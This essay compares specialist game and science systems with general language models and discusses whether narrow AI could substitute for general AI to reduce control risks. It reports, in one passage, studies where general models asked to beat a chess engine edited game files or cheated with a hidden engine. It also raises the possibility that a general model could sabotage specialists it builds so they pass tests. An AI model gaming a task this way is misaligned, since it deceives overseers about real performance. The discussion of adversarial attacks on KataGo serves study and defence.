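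The result depends on treating every labelling as equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* why this assumption is wrong for real problems. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so data with a regular pattern has low complexity. Very few possible strings have such a pattern. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of them can be shortened by k bits or more, which is about one in 524,000 for 20 bits. Averaging over all possible problems therefore means averaging almost entirely over random noise, where there is nothing to learn.

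Real data is highly compressible, and different kinds of data share some of the same structure. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on topics such as airline delays and web page clicks, rearranged them as images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned to predict the labels and generalised to new cases, although the tables had no spatial structure. Language models also favoured simple sequences of numbers, even before training.

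Another no-free-lunch theorem states that every learning method fails on some problem where another method succeeds. The theorem doesn't imply that this problem is chess, or anything else that people care about. The theorems apply equally to AlphaZero's learning method and a language model's, so they can't show that either is better.

Goldblum's results don't establish the strong claim either. They show that one learning method can work well on many kinds of data, which is closer to Sutton's point. Whether one trained network can beat a dedicated one at a particular task depends on the task, the available data and the budgets.

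### Mathematics as a test case

One popular explanation for the engines' lead in chess is that specialists do better at tasks that need a lot of search. Mathematics is a good test of this explanation because a proof may take dozens of steps, each with many alternatives. If search were the deciding factor, specialists should lead there too.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a 2024 system that applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A position is the list of what remains to be proved, and a move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. A network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how far the proof is from complete, and a tree search tries the tactics out. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic,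 so shorter proofs score higher. If a proof splits into two parts that need three and seven more tactics, only the longer part counts, and the score is −7. This rewards AlphaProof for dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

Self-play in chess always begins from the same position, but mathematics has no such starting point. DeepMind therefore needed an enormous supply of problems. A version of Gemini translated about a million of them into Lean, often in several ways, which gave 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to prove or disprove. A faulty translation was still a usable exercise. For very hard problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of the problem in front of it. The table shows how often it succeeded with different amounts of computation per problem:

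| Average computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems, without geometry | Undergraduate contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, taking two to three days on each. AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry specialist, solved another. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system could solve 84% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Gemini proposed hundreds of possible answers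 for problems that asked for an answer.

The specialists' lead lasted about a year. In July 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the Olympiad, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the human time limit. Google had given its model additional training on proofs, so its result didn't come purely from general training. Progress was so fast that Hubert and colleagues' paper, published in November 2025, still described the Olympiad as out of reach for language models.

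In 2026 general models began to settle famous open problems. In May OpenAI (2026) announced a result on one of them, which is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. In 1946 Paul Erdős found a better arrangement, in which the number grows only slightly faster than n, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI's model disproved this conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed δ can be 0.014.

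OpenAI states that it neither trained this model specifically for mathematics nor set it up to search through proof strategies. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise describes a language model trained for general reasoning. Such models still learn from plenty of mathematics, both in text and in checkable problems.

In Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence*, Hassabis notes that language models win gold medals at the Olympiad but "can't really play decent games of chess yet". The best models have since become strong amateurs at chess, but the contrast remains. Both activities involve search, so something other than search must explain the contrast.

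### How mathematics differs from chess

| | Chess | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and complete | Fixed rules of proof, but people can add new concepts |
| Simulator | Exact and extremely fast | Exact in Lean, but slower and only after translation |
| Scoring | Result against an opponent who may also improve | A proof is right or wrong, and one success is enough |
| Possible moves | About 30 in a typical position | Any text that makes a valid step |
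| Prior knowledge | AlphaZero needed none | AlphaProof began with 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics |
| Time | Seconds or minutes per move | Hours in a contest, years in research |

The number of possible moves probably matters most. A chess program can list every legal move and check the replies to each. A mathematician may need to introduce an object that isn't in the problem, and no program can list all the candidates, so the quality of its suggestions matters more than the number of steps it examines. AlphaProof's results support this. After training, it solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, which earlier versions couldn't do even with vastly more search. Giving the trained system 360 times as much computation, from two minutes to 12 hours, added only 10.5 percentage points.

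Good suggestions depend on knowledge, which gives a general model the advantage. Algebraic number theory turned out to be useful for a problem about points in a plane, but nothing outside chess is likely to help an engine choose between two rook moves. Mathematics also suits general models because a mathematician can discard any number of failed attempts once one proof works, whereas a chess player can't take back a move. Researchers also aren't playing against a clock, so a slow model loses little.

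Olympiad geometry is the part of mathematics most like chess, because it has a compact language and a limited set of deductions that a program can check quickly. The hard part is often adding the right extra points to the diagram. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) presents HAGeo, which chooses these points using hand-written rules. HAGeo solved 28 of 30 Olympiad problems, more than the original AlphaGeometry, which used a trained language model for this step. It also solved the geometry problems from 2024 and 2025 within 20 seconds each.

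Adding points at random solved 25 of the 30 problems, about as many as AlphaGeometry. Much of AlphaGeometry's success therefore seems to have come from its deduction program rather than from what its network had learned. HAGeo also counts against the methods claim, because hand-built knowledge outperformed learning. One such case doesn't refute Sutton's claim, which concerns the long run, but extra learning may add little in a small, closed domain.

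### When a specialist's lead should last

The comparison suggests six conditions that help a specialist stay ahead. Each leads to a prediction that future results could contradict.

- Practice is unlimited, cheap and exact. A specialist can then generate all the data it needs, and a general model's earlier learning matters less. If so, specialists should regain ground in robot tasks for which developers build fast, accurate simulators, and should struggle where every attempt needs a real robot.
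- The possible moves are few and the goal is fixed. Within mathematics, dedicated programs should hold out longest in closed areas such as Olympiad geometry, probably by being much cheaper per problem. They should do worst in areas such as combinatorics, where AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of past Olympiad problems, compared with 75.7% in number theory.
- Knowledge from elsewhere adds little. Pretraining a chess network on ordinary text should make it no stronger after enough self-play, provided its size and speed stay the same. A clear gain would be good evidence for the strong claim.
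- The score has no ceiling. General models should draw level with specialists wherever a perfect result is possible, as in tasks with a definite right answer. Gaps should persist in contests where a slightly better player keeps winning.
- Time per decision is short. The gap between a general model and a specialist should widen as the clock gets faster. GPT-5.6 Sol's sharp drop in score when its games stopped pausing fits this.
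- Someone keeps improving the specialist. General models should overtake abandoned programs first. In poker, an unaided language model should beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion, well before it beats GTO Wizard AI.

Chess meets all these conditions, though it meets the one about ceilings only in part, because perfect play probably leads to a draw. As engines approach perfection, a general model could start to draw with them without becoming the better player. If a general model won matches against the current Stockfish, with equal time and hardware and no engine inside it, this account of why specialists lead would be badly wrong.

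## What specialist leads mean for narrow AI as a substitute for general AI

If specialists can stay far ahead in some fields, society might get much of what it wants from AI without building systems that can do everything. Some safety researchers propose taking this route deliberately, because they fear that people could lose control of an AI that is highly capable, acts on its own and understands the world broadly. Chess and Go programs are already superhuman but don't raise this fear.

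### Proposals for narrow AI

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that general intelligence can be a property of a large collection of services rather than of a single agent. Each service has a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. The collection is general because one of its services develops new ones. When someone needs a task done that no existing service covers, the development service builds and tests a system for it. Drexler expects this to grow out of the gradual automation of AI research, without any program that rewrites itself.

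Drexler wants to limit an AI system's task more than its knowledge, so he isn't quite proposing to build only narrow systems. His translation service might know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. He also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that bad actors could misuse the services, and that people will probably build general agents unless someone prevents it.

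Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to prevent it. Aguirre, a physicist, describes AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, and locates the danger where all three are high. His definition of narrow AI is close to that of a specialist here. He proposes four measures:

- official accounting of the computing power that companies use to train and run AI;
- hard caps on that computing power;
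- strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties, with exemptions for more limited ones;
- regulation that gets stricter as systems get more capable and more general.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, describes the AI that would remain. "Tool AI" includes any system that people can reliably control and that lacks at least one of the three properties. AlphaGo qualifies because it is capable but narrow. A system with two of the properties is more useful but riskier, so it would need careful management. Aguirre accepts that waiting to build general AI would delay some medical advances, but he thinks the wait is worth it because people can still build it once they know how to do so safely.

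Other proposals limit autonomy instead of generality. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with broad knowledge and little autonomy, which would explain and predict but not act. The success of chess engines is evidence about giving up generality, but it is weak evidence about whether a broad system without autonomy would work.

### The case for agents

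Independent writer Gwern Branwen makes the best-known opposing case in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. A tool, in his sense, gives people information and leaves them to act on it, while an agent acts on its own. He argues that agents will win for two reasons.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If software speeds up a share p of a process by a factor s, the whole process speeds up by

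1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a human check takes half the time of each decision. Even if the software becomes infinitely fast, the process can only double in speed. The better the software gets, the more its owner gains by removing the human.

The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Self-play then made it superhuman, because it could try positions that no human game contained. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it doesn't cover safety.

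Later critics have taken up both points. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a LessWrong post, agrees with Gwern and doubts that humanity will collectively stop short of building full agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intended. It adds that AI companies want agents because their customers do. Companies now sell agents, which supports the commercial part of this forecast.

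But agency and breadth are separate properties. AlphaZero learned from its own actions and chooses its own moves, so it is an agent in Gwern's sense, yet each trained network plays only one game. Gwern's argument is therefore strong against plans to keep AI passive but much weaker against plans to keep it narrow, since someone could accept all of it and still favour specialised agents.

### The argument from chess

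The argument from chess to narrow AI has four steps:

1. Chess engines are far better than any human.
2. They have no aims outside the board.
3. General models aren't displacing them.
4. People can therefore get superhuman work in other fields from similar systems, without general AI.

The first step is well supported, and Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with an engine's help, strengthens it further. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. By about 2007, human errors, some as minor as a mouse slip, increasingly decided games. This history is also a problem for Aguirre, who wants people to remain closely involved in what their tools do, because once a tool is good enough, a person who overrules it may only make the result worse.

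The second step is also true, because of how engines like Stockfish search. Stockfish looks for whatever raises its evaluation, but it searches only sequences of legal moves. Nothing in its search represents an off switch, a rival's computer or the person at the keyboard, so more computing power improves only its chess. General models asked to beat a strong engine have sometimes tampered with the game, which a board-only engine cannot do. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts a Palisade Research study in which losing models edited the game's files. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found cheating rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, in chess and Go tasks that offered a hidden engine.

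However, a narrow task doesn't guarantee this kind of safety. A video recommender with a single goal, such as keeping people watching, is as specialised as Stockfish, but its actions affect what people see and believe. Gwern notes that YouTube moved from predicting the next video to choosing videos by reinforcement learning. Stockfish is safe because everything it can observe or change is harmless, and designers of other narrow systems would have to preserve that property.

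The third step holds for chess, where the best unaided language model is still well over a thousand points behind Stockfish. Developers also continue to make new specialists. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an agent for an online strategy game. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during its time on the public ladder of 14,616 players, and it beat the two strongest humans significantly more often than it lost to them.

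The evidence from Go is less clear. According to *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, the general models tested in January 2026 chose good moves less often than a network that imitates beginners, which scored 67.4%. But the researchers also trained a language model called LoGos on Go, and it reached expert level while remaining good at mathematics and programming. That is still far below KataGo, so LoGos didn't displace the specialist, but it does show that developers can add a specialist's skill to a general model without ruining its other abilities.

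The third step has already failed in other fields. General models overtook the Olympiad mathematics specialists in about a year, and they now beat dedicated robot models on tests that allow long pauses. Chess meets nearly all the conditions for a lasting specialist lead, so it is not representative of the work people want AI to do. The fourth step therefore needs evidence from outside games.

### Plasma control and protein structure

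Critics can reasonably object that success at chess won't carry over to useful work, which rarely has fixed rules, a simulator that takes little compute, and a single score all at once. Two scientific tasks provide a test of how broadly this objection applies.

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that holds an extremely hot gas, or plasma, with magnetic fields, in the hope of producing energy by nuclear fusion. The plasma can drift into the wall within milliseconds, so a controller must constantly adjust the magnets. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* in 2022 that they had trained a small network to do this by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then run it on a real tokamak in Lausanne. It set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets.

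Plasma control lacks some of the advantages of chess. The simulator was slow and only approximately accurate, so the researchers had to steer training away from conditions it modelled badly. The task also had no natural score, so they wrote one by combining targets for the plasma's position, shape and current. But the physics stays fixed, and the controller only needs to read sensors and set voltages.

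Specialists very probably still lead at magnet control in 2026. A language model that takes 2.5 seconds to reply would miss 25,000 commands, and many experiments in the Lausanne machine would be over before it answered. The serious competition comes from conventional controllers designed by engineers, which are also specialists. A general model could help write or train a better controller, as language models have done for simulated robots, but a small, fast program would still have to run the magnets.

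Protein structure prediction is even less like chess. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the task is to predict that shape from the order of the amino acids. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 system, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, rather than from a simulator or self-play. It also compared each protein with related ones from other species, because positions in the chain that tend to mutate together are often close in the folded shape.

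The task has a clear score because researchers can compare a prediction with a measured structure. In a 2020 contest on unpublished structures, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. The Keep The Future Human chapter puts AlphaFold 2's computation at about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, which would leave it far below any cap aimed at general models.

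A specialist almost certainly still leads in protein structure prediction too. The evidence is indirect, because a general model can run AlphaFold or a similar program when a task requires a structure, so there is little reason for it to predict the structure itself. Knowledge of ordinary text also seems unlikely to help much in placing thousands of atoms. But the specialists have become broader. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. It is still a specialist by the definition used here, but a company that keeps extending such a system might eventually produce something harder to classify.

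These cases weaken the objection but don't remove it. A specialist doesn't need a perfect simulator if it has an approximate one or a large collection of measured answers, and it doesn't need a natural score if engineers can write one. But both tasks are parts of larger jobs. Someone still has to decide which protein to target, run the clinical trials and respond when a patient reacts badly. If predicting structures took a tenth of the time in a drug project, making it instantaneous would shorten the project by only a tenth.

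Aguirre proposes that human experts do the remaining work with better tools. This is feasible, but it makes narrow AI only a partial substitute for general AI, since it speeds up some steps of a job and leaves the rest at human speed. Some jobs are also hard to divide. Aguirre concedes in a footnote to the Keep The Future Human chapter that driving is nominally a narrow task, but driving safely in unusual situations takes extensive knowledge of the world.

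### How attackers beat KataGo

Aguirre also accepts that narrow systems may have weaknesses that others can exploit. For example, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. These programs played by the normal rules and had no access to KataGo's weights, but they could use its network to evaluate any position. They learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of from self-play.

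The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It left a few stray stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo, whose position looked secure, passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules, KataGo got no points for the territory containing the stray stones, so it lost. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, although training it took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang's team then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker.

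The second attacker found a deeper weakness in how KataGo judges large loops of stones. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo form a large closed loop around a small group, then gradually surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it can no longer be saved. The attacker won over 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

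The attacker otherwise plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned its method and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs. Self-play had produced a program that could beat any professional in a normal game but misjudged a pattern that a novice can learn to handle.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added examples of the loop attack to its training. Tseng's team ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. They also trained a new Go program from scratch with a transformer, in case the convolutional design of earlier networks was to blame. Each defence worked well against the attackers it had been trained on or against the original one, so they trained new attackers:

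| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack, KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same program, different kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| More examples, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

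The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, and none of the defences stopped every new attacker. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the loop. A person would find these variations about equally easy to handle, but a network that had learned to stop one often failed against the next.

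Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more hopeful result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Starting from positions that already contained a loop, the original attacker beat it in 23.91% of games, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network. They didn't train a new attacker against it, though, so it may still be vulnerable to one. When Tseng and colleagues tested their own transformer, the original attacker won only 2.5% of games against it at a modest search setting, but a retrained one won 78% against it with far more search.

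Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo is vulnerable to deliberate attack because it trained through self-play, against copies that shared its blind spots. If they are right, any system trained this way, narrow or general, could have the same weakness. Language models also fail under deliberate attack, so the KataGo results are no reason to prefer them to narrow systems.

KataGo gives a reason to distrust a specialist's average performance. Aguirre wants autonomous tools to come with an estimated probability of failure and a reason to believe the estimate. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents would have suggested a probability close to zero, which was badly wrong against an unusual opponent. This problem matters more for detecting fraud or computer viruses, where criminals look for weaknesses in the program, than for work on proteins or plasmas, where there is no opponent. But a reactor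 may still enter a state that wasn't in its controller's training, and the consequences would be worse than losing a game.

### Where specialists come from

General models can now produce specialists on request, including playable chess engines and robot controllers. A world that relied on narrow AI might therefore still depend on general AI to build its narrow systems. Gwern's essay describes an early form of this problem, in which developing a tool may require another AI that could itself be dangerous.

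Drexler's proposal allows such a supplier, because it counts developing new services as a service. His safeguard is to keep development separate from use. A translation program doesn't need to contain the system that built it, and people can test the finished program thoroughly before relying on it. This separation limits what the program can do, but it doesn't settle who controls the system that built it.

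People can also build and use specialists without a general model. Stockfish, KataGo, AlphaZero, AlphaFold 2 and Swift all achieved superhuman or near-laboratory results, and their developers had no help from a capable language model. The finished programs also run without one, so they would work just as well if general models became unavailable.

This reply shows that narrow systems can exist without general ones, but not that people could produce as many of them. AlphaFold took a large expert team several years and relied on decades of other people's measurements. Most tasks don't justify that much effort. A general model can build a specialist system for a minor task in an afternoon, and it can adapt one when conditions change, such as when Swift has to fly a new course. Some specialists have also needed general models during training. AlphaProof learned from millions of problems that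 Gemini had translated into formal statements.

A compromise would be to use general models only to build specialist systems, under close supervision, and to deploy only the specialists. People would then have to check the specialists carefully, because a program can pass every automatic test and still lack an important rule, as code world models have shown. Sabotage would be harder to find than an accidental omission, because the general model could design it to pass the tests.

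The compromise would also give up some of the safety that the proposals seek, because the general model would still exist and someone could use it directly. Aguirre's caps are meant to prevent that, but he wrote in early 2025 and considered tools manageable as long as they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of that time. General models have since become far more capable, and companies sell them as agents. A government that adopted his plan now would have to restrict systems that businesses already use and persuade those businesses to accept slower, more expensive specialists instead.
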